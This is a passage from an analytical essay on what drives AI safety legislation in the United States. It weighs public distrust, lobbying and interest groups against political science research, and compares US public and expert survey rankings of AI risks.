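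All of them are advocates with something to gain from being right. Trahan was promoting her own bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Bores was asking for votes. Carson raises money for candidates who favour AI safeguards and was likely to run for president himself, according to Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). Public Citizen chose which polls to cite, and several came from groups that campaign for regulation. Its memo also claims that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's "development and deployment", but most of the polls it cites show people wanting slower or more regulated development.

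Bores's campaign is a poor test of the theory, although he presented it as one. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher even though his side spent more. Fortune (2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety, including one backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Lasher promised not to take direction from either side. It is also not clear that legislators were frightened. Trahan wrote in December that lawmakers across the country were asking how far they could go.

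Industry spending may make distrust more useful to supporters of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observes that industry-backed groups made AI a more visible issue for voters as they tried to influence the debate. That matters because distrust gives legislators a reason to act only if some votes depend on it. Most of the Republicans whom AI political committees backed in November lost (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026), but Republicans did badly that year in any case.

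The political argument is weakest in its claim that only distrust gives lawmakers a reason to regulate. This assumes that the industry is a single opponent and that the public is unorganised. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group Carson co-founded, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's money was for public education rather than campaigning, and that both Public First Action and Leading the Future support some safeguards. A legislator might therefore vote for a safety law because a wealthy company or donor wants it, or because experts have persuaded them that it is needed.

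### Which risk, and which regulator

Lawmakers can't tell from distrust of a company which risk to address. A parent who distrusts a chatbot company may want age checks, and someone who lives near a planned data centre may want limits on its electricity use. Bores said in Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) that most Americans want guardrails but don't know which policies would provide them. His own plan covered children's safety, privacy, deepfakes, data centres, jobs and frontier models.

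Politicians can also respond to the same distrust with incompatible remedies. Abdul El-Sayed, then running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed public ownership of AI companies, according to The New Republic. But Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, concluded that voters want the government to protect them and make the economy fairer rather than run the industry. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between compromise and sweeping regulation. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Trahan introduced her bill with a Republican, some Democrats and advocacy groups objected that it would fail to rein in AI companies.

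A legislature with time for only one AI bill learns little from polls about which to choose, because majorities approve of almost every rule pollsters describe. In the surveys Public Citizen collected, 87 percent of voters wanted political advertisements to disclose the use of generative AI, 86 percent of parents wanted chatbots to warn minors about violent or harmful content, and 73 percent of Americans wanted a government board to approve advanced models before release.

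Public distrust is a better guide to who should test AI products than to what they should test for. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to do the testing, as one would expect from people who don't believe a company's account of itself. But someone still has to decide what the experts should look for. An auditor who looks only for content harmful to children could approve a model that deceives its developers.

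Carson offered a way around the problem when he told Roll Call that harms such as bias, dangers to children and students' overreliance on AI weaken the institutions society will need for dealing with misaligned systems. If he is right, laws against these familiar harms also help with misalignment. This is plausible, but the benefit would be long-term, and a parental consent rule would not itself detect or correct misalignment.

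Distrust of government creates a different difficulty, because most safety laws need a competent agency to enforce them. A 2023 poll in the Public Citizen memo found that 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56 percent would support a federal agency to regulate AI. So at least 26 percent of voters distrusted the executives but did not support the agency. In a 2025 poll, likely voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. In a Fox News poll that December, only one in ten voters thought the president should regulate it.

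These attitudes could block a federal regulator, especially if companies that oppose regulation encourage them. They could also push legislators towards state laws, outside auditors and the right to sue. None of these fully replaces an agency, since auditors need standards and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. The asymmetry principle would also apply to regulators, because the public doesn't see the accidents an agency prevents but trusts it less after one it misses. The agency might then lose the budget or powers it needs to prevent the next accident.

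### How its predictions differ

If fear drives AI law, new laws should follow widely reported injuries, but if distrust drives it, evidence of misconduct should be enough. If a company hid a dangerous test result but nobody was hurt, fear would lead to little legislation, while distrust would lead to demands for disclosure, audits and protection for employees who report wrongdoing. If someone instead committed a shocking crime with a freely available model that no large company controls, fear alone would still produce a law, but distrust of companies would give legislators much less reason to pass one.

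The two views also differ on what to expect once news coverage declines. Fear should subside unless new cases renew it, whereas distrust, if it is as hard to reverse as Slovic thought, should sustain pressure for rules even when there is little news. If distrust drives safety laws, bills should also do better where people distrust AI companies more, even if the same harms are in the news everywhere. This is hard to test because scandals that frighten people also make them distrust the companies involved.

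The frontier-model laws are hard to explain on the first view and fit this one better. But if distrust were strong enough to overcome industry opposition, we would also expect it to protect a bill's requirements, and the RAISE Act doesn't fit that expectation well. CNBC reports that the changes New York's governor insisted on weakened the act's reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then supported the law while still opposing Bores.

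## The view that lawmakers and organised interests decide what laws contain

The bargaining over the RAISE Act is what many political scientists would expect. In their view, public opinion can put AI on a legislature's agenda, but bill sponsors, experts, companies and governors settle what the law requires. Most of the evidence comes from other policy areas, where scholars have compared polls with policy for decades.

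### Whether majorities get what they want

The best-known study is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the wealthy. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

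They also scored the position of powerful interest groups. If F groups strongly favoured a change and f somewhat favoured it, while O strongly opposed it and o somewhat opposed it, the score was

ln(F + 0.5f + 1) − ln(O + 0.5o + 1)

The logarithms give each extra group less weight than the one before. With five groups strongly opposed and none in favour, the score is −ln 6, or about −1.8.

Each of the three measures predicted policy on its own, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the other two barely changed. With the other influences held constant, the predicted chance that a policy change would be adopted was about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens wanted it. That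 chance rose from 16 percent when interest groups strongly opposed the change to 47 percent when they strongly favoured it.

Critics have focused on the figure of 0.03. Affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell statistically whose opinion mattered. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, and the estimate was still near zero in more than 20 percent of trials. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, simply counts how often each group got its way. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) reports that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the questions. On the other 185, they got their way at similar rates, with a small advantage for the rich. Bashir calculates that middle-income Americans got their way in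 47 percent of these disputes.

Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even when the middle class and the affluent support a policy to different degrees, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class. Gilens disputes that this is enough in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. He and Page had already objected that people who get their way only when elites agree with them have no real influence. The dispute continued in May 2026, when an exchange on a statistics blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?*, discussed a paper arguing that the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!"

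Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43 percent of the time. This result matters more for AI law than the dispute over income, because almost any AI safety measure is a change, and interest groups more often oppose changes than support them. But the study is limited as evidence for this view. The three influences it measured together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. It also recorded whether a change happened, not who chose the wording, so it provides little evidence about the details of a law.

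### Salience and quiet politics

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared each state's laws with their estimates of public opinion there on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, education and health care. States where more people supported a policy were more likely to have it. Yet the law matched the majority's wishes only about half the time, roughly as often as it would by chance.

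These findings are compatible. Suppose support for an audit rule ranges from 52 to 80 percent across the states, and only states above 66 percent adopt it. Adoption then depends entirely on the level of public support, but in every state below 66 percent the majority doesn't get the rule it wants. Majorities favour most AI rules, so a fair test of responsiveness is whether states with larger majorities are more likely to adopt them.

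Lax and Phillips found that laws matched public opinion more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, found that states were more likely to move towards the majority's position when opinion was lopsided. Opinion on AI is lopsided too, but the issue has little salience, at least in polls on voters' priorities.

Some of the mismatch may arise before legislators cast a final vote. Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 votes by legislators with majority opinion in their own districts, using 32 laws from nine states where citizens can force a referendum on a law. The legislators voted with the majority 66 percent of the time, a figure that also appears in the published version, Matsusaka (2025). The gap between 66 percent and a half could arise because committee chairs, amendments and vetoes block or change popular bills.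 However, laws that provoke a referendum are unusual, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation for why salience matters so much. It studies the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, where managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians gained little by mastering it and relied on the managers' expertise, as journalists largely did too. Executive pay angered the public, so managers had less control over the rules on it. Gilens and Page trace a similar idea to an earlier scholar, E. E. Schattschneider, who suggested that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when an issue has low visibility.

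The public may pay attention to an AI bill's purpose but not its details. Parents, for example, may know that a bill protects children from companion chatbots without knowing whether its definition of "companion chatbot" covers a general-purpose assistant that millions of children use for homework. If Culpepper is right, companies will have more success narrowing the definition than defeating the bill. But his argument works best where an industry is united, and AI companies often disagree about regulation.

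### Problems, proposals and openings

The idea that the public influences the agenda more than the text of laws owes a lot to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon based the book on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. Elections, lobbying campaigns and shifts in the national mood change what is politically possible.

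A law becomes likely when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people with a favourite proposal, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, wait for one to open and then present their proposal as the solution to whatever problem is getting attention. Kingdon found that prominent figures such as presidents and members of Congress did most to set the agenda, while less visible people such as academics, civil servants and legislative staff had more influence over which options the politicians chose from.

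This helps explain where the text of a popular law comes from. Frightened parents can demand action on chatbots, but a legislator who wants to act in the current session needs a draft to work from. Brennen notes that most 2026 companion chatbot laws build on those California and New York enacted in 2025. A few earlier drafters therefore influenced the law in many states.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2019), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting*, surveyed state legislators about disaster preparedness and found that those who reported contact with policy entrepreneurs were more likely to have introduced legislation. The contact may not have caused this, since entrepreneurs are likely to approach legislators who are already interested. On AI, *Looking through a policy window* (Schiff, 2023) found that advocates of AI ethics had "remarkable success" in drawing attention to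 social and ethical questions in Washington. But their concerns were only partly incorporated into federal policy, which still emphasised its traditional economic and geopolitical goals.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply to past laws than to future ones, because after any law passes, a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that preceded it.

### What gets a legislator's attention

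*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested one part of this process. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the organisation. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar on AI.

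*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent relative to the control group and stories by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Emphasising ethics worked as well as emphasising economics. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had no AI laws or their legislature had more staff and resources.

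The experiment shows that an outside group can cheaply win legislators' attention for an AI issue without a public outcry, but not that it can change a law, because a legislator who clicks may not vote differently. The success of the stories also fits the theory that vivid cases drive lawmaking.

Schiff and Schiff's experiment did not include opinion polls, but a Danish experiment, *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, tested interest in public opinion by emailing more than 6,000 candidates an invitation to open a report on social problems. When the email highlighted public opinion, 26.5 percent opened the report, almost the same share as when it highlighted statistics. Interest groups appear to understand that public opinion draws politicians' attention. In *Information, politicization, and reputation*, Stevens and Willems (2024) studied 158 groups that lobbied the European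 Commission and found that emphasising support for their position generally gained them more influence over its agenda than emphasising expertise. Because lobbyists can use public opinion as a resource, it is hard to treat lobbying and public opinion as rival causes.

CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state lawmakers respond to both national politicians and their own constituents, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence than other citizens. A national majority that distrusts AI could then influence lawmakers less than a smaller group of party activists does.

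### How AI bills lose provisions and gain opponents

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, followed four state AI measures from 2019 to 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed over how to regulate it. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans gave much more weight to private companies' views.

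Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was a bias problem, and others doubted that anyone could prove a tool was unbiased. The sponsor dropped the requirement and kept a rule that opened the tools' documentation to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously.

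The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, played a central part in drafting and amending that bill. His members stood to lose business if courts used software to release more people without bail. So an organised interest did help write the law, but it was an industry that wanted AI regulated, and public distrust of AI doesn't seem to have been needed.

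Two Colorado cases suggest that a bill's prospects depend partly on who testifies. In 2021, ten insurance associations testified against a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI or asked for radical changes to it, while civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The facial recognition bill won some Republican votes even though it imposed stricter controls than the insurance bill.

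The sponsors may also have benefited from combining schools with policing, which already divided the parties. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, where a sponsor attaches a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favourable politics. They think AI becomes partisan when a bill links it to an existing dispute, such as racial discrimination, or uses stronger tools than notice and consent. Partisan differences have since appeared even in popular areas. Brennen reports that Republican-backed chatbot bills are more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

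The four cases show how organised groups and party divisions can change the text of a proposal, but not how often this happens, because Jacobson and colleagues chose only proposals that became law and did not measure public opinion on them. Developers have also become better at lobbying since 2022.

### Why some states act and others don't

Two Brookings Institution studies cover more bills in less detail. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills to learn which states introduce AI legislation. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of characteristics associated with an outcome. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, and high incomes with a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states introduced few bills.

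Their March study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), examined which bills pass. By October 2025, legislators had passed 38.6 percent of the bills on responsible governance, many of which concern how government runs its own operations. They had passed 15.5 percent of the bills on transparency and trust, and a still smaller share of those that protect individuals. If public demand decided what passes, protective bills would probably have done better. But many of them were still pending, and states passed a good number of chatbot laws in 2026.

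Bills also tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to stall. Yet fewer bills failed in states with strong business environments, which the researchers attribute to companies helping to improve drafts. Industry influence could explain either pattern, so neither is good evidence of it without records of lobbying. The studies also don't include polls on AI. Because a state's party leaning partly reflects what its voters want, even the clearest result can't separate politicians' preferences from the public's.

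### Testing the view

If organised interests decide what laws contain, some rules should remain popular in polls for years without becoming law, especially rules that voters seldom think about. Federal approval of advanced models before release may be one such rule. It is popular in the polling that Public Citizen cites and Congress has not required it, though distrust of the federal government could also explain why. The success rate of state AI bills may also support this view. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 175 laws among 1,116 state AI bills introduced from 2020 to 2025, or about 16 percent, which is little better than the rate for the average state bill despite the popularity of AI bills. The comparison is crude because a popular subject also attracts many duplicate bills.

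If this view is right, bills should also lose provisions after companies object, even when the public prefers the stronger version, as may have happened with the frontier-model bills in California and New York. An amendment that follows an objection does not prove this, since companies sometimes identify real drafting errors. A convincing example would be the loss of a provision that pollsters described accurately, companies opposed and independent experts considered workable. Comparing provisions within one bill would also help, because the sponsor, legislature and companies are the same. If Culpepper is right, provisions that reach the news should survive more often than obscure ones.

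The view would be weaker if, among states with similar wealth and party control, those where people distrust AI companies more passed stricter laws. It would also be weaker if legislators restored a technical requirement after a public outcry, despite united industry opposition and the threat of campaign spending by AI investors. The defeat of a single company would prove little, because a rival firm, a union or a parents' group may have wanted the law. Almost every law has some organised supporter, which makes the view easy to defend after the fact. A fair test would therefore record each group's position before the outcome is known.

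Even then, lobbying records and amendments could understate the public's influence. A legislator who expects voters to punish a weak bill may never introduce one, and a company that expects to lose may not bother to object.

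## What the public and AI experts fear, and which rules they want

Surveys from 2024 to 2026 suggest that the public and AI experts disagree strongly about how good AI will be for society, but much less about what could go badly wrong and whom to trust. The surveys also show that how much the two groups disagree depends on which experts are asked. If both groups ranked the dangers of AI in the same order, it would matter much less whether legislators listened to voters or to specialists, and the argument that public fear steers law to the wrong risks would be much weaker.

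### What Americans fear

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found more negative than positive views in each. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, nearly half thought so.

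Job loss is the most widely shared worry. In the same poll, nearly eight in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expected it to create more than it destroyed. The AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, found similar concern, with about eight in ten wanting the government to prioritise protecting workers. Roughly the same share wanted it to keep AI under human control.

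In that poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast". Neither party has gained much from this unease. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. Voters who want stricter rules therefore have no obvious party to vote for, which makes it harder for distrust of AI to decide elections.

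Besides unemployment, many Americans say they fear that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent were very concerned about this and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. The poll came out at the end of September, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised these figures. In the same poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

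People evidently do worry about loss of control once a pollster describes it, even if they seldom think about it otherwise.

Quinnipiac also asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, a more direct measure of distrust than most polls use. Three percent chose "a lot" and 21 percent "some", while 45 percent had no trust at all.

### AI professionals are more hopeful but not more trusting

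The best direct comparison of the public with AI experts is now two years old. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts living in the United States that autumn. They drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, on subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics. Nobody knows the exact makeup of the AI profession, so the researchers could not weight the experts' answers to match it, and the expert results describe only those who replied.

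Those experts were far more optimistic than the public. Fifty-six percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Three-quarters expected to benefit personally, compared with a quarter of the public, but people who work on AI probably have more to gain from it. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and only 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country, so a sample with more women would have been less optimistic.

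*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter on particular worries, shows that the public worried more than experts about some risks but not others. Fifty-six percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses, against 25 percent of experts, and 57 percent were this concerned about losing human connection, against 37 percent of experts. But 70 percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were this concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 55 percent of each group about biased decisions. Sixty-two percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, against 33 percent of the public.

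The public and the experts were closest in their distrust of companies and government. Fifty-nine percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty-two percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. Most people in both groups worried more that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far.

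This is good evidence that distrust of AI companies does not come simply from ignorance of the technology. Where the experts worked mattered more. Sixty percent of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, about the same as the public, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. Company employees may know about safety work that outsiders don't see, or may find it hard to think badly of the firm that pays them.

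McClain and colleagues do not discuss worries about misalignment or loss of control. Their survey can show how the public and AI professionals differ on jobs or misinformation, but not on the dangers that most concern alignment researchers.

### How risk specialists rank the dangers

The best source for a ranking that includes those dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the 272-expert study behind the MIT ranking mentioned earlier. Its participants identify, assess or deal with harms from AI, and each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Many of McClain and colleagues' experts would not have qualified, because they build AI without studying its dangers.

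The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the participants rated 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to weapons, and could give reasons. In October and again in November, they read the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings. The method lets people learn from good arguments without knowing who made them. Seventy-nine percent of the panel completed all three rounds.

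Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something less tangible on the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities an expert gives the five levels, the expected severity is

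1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 percent to severity levels 1 through 5, and another assigns 0, 15, 55, 30 and 0 percent. Both have an expected severity of 3.15, but the first sees a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the highest level, and the second sees none. Ranking risks by average severity can therefore give a different order than ranking them by the chance of catastrophe.

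The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that both would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average ratings for the five risks it rated most severe, and for misalignment.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
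|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident.

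Misalignment did not make the top five, but its ranking understates the panel's concern. The experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, which ranked fifth because they were more confident that false information would do moderate harm. The top-ranked category, dangerous capabilities, also included some of the harm that misaligned systems could do.

Experts estimated that the mitigations would cut the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by nearly half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Besides the three risks in the table that remained above 10 percent, environmental harm was at 12 percent and inequality and unemployment at 11 percent.

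These probabilities are startling partly because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, so the estimates do not mean that the panel expected a one in five chance of a million deaths from weapons and cyberattacks. Setting $100 billion in losses equal to a million deaths values a life at $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when they weigh safety rules.

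The panel may also have been unusually worried. People who are alarmed about AI are more likely to volunteer for a study of its risks, and some participants nominated themselves. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 percent completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more probable than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Seventy-nine percent of the panellists who gave a location lived in North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

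A general tendency to worry would raise all 24 estimates but might not change their order much. Having a different group of panellists rate each risk is a bigger problem for the ranking. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, for example, and people who choose to study that subject probably think it is serious. The ranking might have been different if every panellist had rated every risk.

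One question asked every expert on the panel to pick, from the full list of risks, the three that concerned them most. Their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27 percent, followed by power centralisation with 24 percent and disinformation with 22 percent.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on it, came eighth in this list but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been responding to how prominent a risk was outside their own field, or to something the severity scale didn't measure. Both explanations are plausible. On that scale, a risk that kills a few dozen people is "substantial", the middle level, however young the victims are. An expert could accept that score and still think it intolerable for a company to sell teenagers a product that encourages some of them to kill themselves. If experts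 did reason this way, they share some of the public's reasons for caring about companion chatbots, even though their severity scores don't reflect this.

Neither of these expert surveys reports the views of alignment researchers separately. The closest group is the 125 panellists who rated the risk of misalignment, all of whom claimed expertise in it. Some are probably alignment researchers, while others may work on policy or ethics. Their opinions ranged from thinking that a misaligned system could quickly become catastrophic to doubting that today's AI has goals at all. One wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how goals emerge in these systems. The 17 percent is an average of these opposing opinions, and alignment researchers alone might have given a higher figure.

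### Where the rankings agree

The following comparison can show whether the groups emphasise the same dangers, but it combines questions that measure different things. The percentage of people who are worried does not measure how bad they expect the harm to be, and the panel's ratings cover the world rather than the United States.

| Subject | US public | McClain and colleagues' experts | Delphi panel |
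|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 56% highly concerned | 25% highly concerned | 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, even with mitigations |
| False information | 66% highly concerned | 70% highly concerned | Fifth by severity |
| Human connection | 57% highly concerned about losing it | 37% highly concerned about losing it | Overreliance 20th by severity, eighth among top concerns |
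| People using AI to do harm | Worries 52% more than autonomous AI does | About two-thirds highly concerned about impersonation | Weapons and cyberattacks tied for first by severity, and first among top concerns |
| AI acting on its own | Worries 33% more than human misuse does | Not reported | Misalignment outside the top five by severity |
| Concentrated power | 74% have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders | 55% have little or no confidence in companies | Fourth by severity, second among top concerns |

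The public and the Delphi panel both worry more about deliberate misuse than about AI systems acting on their own. Both also think AI could do serious economic damage. On this, the panel is closer to the public than to McClain and colleagues' experts, who are less worried. The panel's worry about a race between developers also roughly resembles the view of the 64 percent of Americans who think AI is developing too fast.

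The public and experts probably agree on concentrated power too, but the evidence is indirect. People who distrust the heads of AI companies may think them dishonest rather than fear that they will become too powerful. On human control, McClain and colleagues found that 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of experts wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives. That is a much more modest wish than keeping the ability to switch off a dangerous system.

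The clearest differences are that AI professionals expect much more good from the technology than the public does and worry less that it will leave people lonely. Both groups of experts seem to give emotional harm less weight than the public does, although the panel's list of top concerns makes this less certain. The surveys give no evidence that the public dismisses catastrophic risk while experts take it seriously. If legislators neglect catastrophic risk, the public's opinion of that risk doesn't easily explain why, though the public's priorities might.

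### What the polls can hide

Few voters name AI when pollsters ask an open-ended question about their main issue, and it ranks low even when pollsters list it as an option. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people said they cared about. Half of those voters thought AI was moving too fast.

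This matters when comparing the public with experts, who think about AI every day. An expert who picks weapons as a top concern probably has a settled view, while a member of the public who says that AI might threaten human survival may be considering the idea for the first time.

Answers also depend on the choices available. Roser points out that when a recent Pew survey offered a middle option, 37 percent chose it, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited. In a 2024 Pew survey, McClain and colleagues asked people whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. Forty-three percent expected harm, 24 percent expected benefit and the rest were unsure. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether AI's effect on them would be positive or negative, and counted "equally positive and negative" as a separate answer. Thirty-one percent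 said negative, 23 percent said positive and 27 percent chose the middle. The questions differ in other ways, but many of the people who expected harm in the 2024 survey seem to have been ambivalent.

How divided the parties look also depends on what a poll asks. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap nearly as wide as any in these polls. But the two parties gave similar answers when AP-NORC asked how important it was to keep AI under human control. Democrats seem to fear AI more intensely, but both parties accept the general case for supervising it.

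Most polls also don't make people choose between competing goals. Respondents in the AP-NORC poll could call both protecting workers and promoting innovation very important without saying which should take priority when the two conflict. Quinnipiac did mention a tradeoff when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were still in favour. But slower development isn't much of a sacrifice to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast.

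Support for AI safety rules falls when voters have to weigh them against innovation and leadership in AI. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October survey of about 500 likely voters in each state by Inquire, a Republican polling firm. More than 80 percent in both states supported government safety tests before AI systems are released. But when the alternative was putting innovation first, only 67 percent wanted the country to pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it did not always lead the global AI race. Even that wording somewhat favored regulation, because few people oppose reasonable measures. The drop suggests that some support for safety rules is weak, although two-thirds is still a large majority for states where Republicans were defending Senate seats.

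Knowing who paid for a poll helps in interpreting its results. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned the poll that Gold describes, which mainly found that voters of both parties want the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. If the question used those words, voters would have agreed about almost any technology. Inquire doesn't say in its memo who paid for its poll, but it advises candidates that supporting "common-sense safety measures" will help them.

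A poll can still be accurate when its sponsor has an interest in the results. Bores's poll found a smaller share of people who think AI is moving too fast than AP-NORC's did, and its published results included the embarrassing finding that AI came last among voters' concerns. Independent polls also find strong support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, for example, found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

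### Which rules people prefer

Each of the ten proposals tested in the Iowa and Ohio survey had at least 73 percent support in both states, though their ranking is more informative than the totals.

| Proposal | Iowa | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous AI from enemies | 94% | 93% |
| Stronger parental controls | 90% | 93% |
| Government safety testing before release | 85% | 87% |
| Chatbots must say they are AI | 81% | 85% |
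| Bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions | 73–77% | 73–77% |

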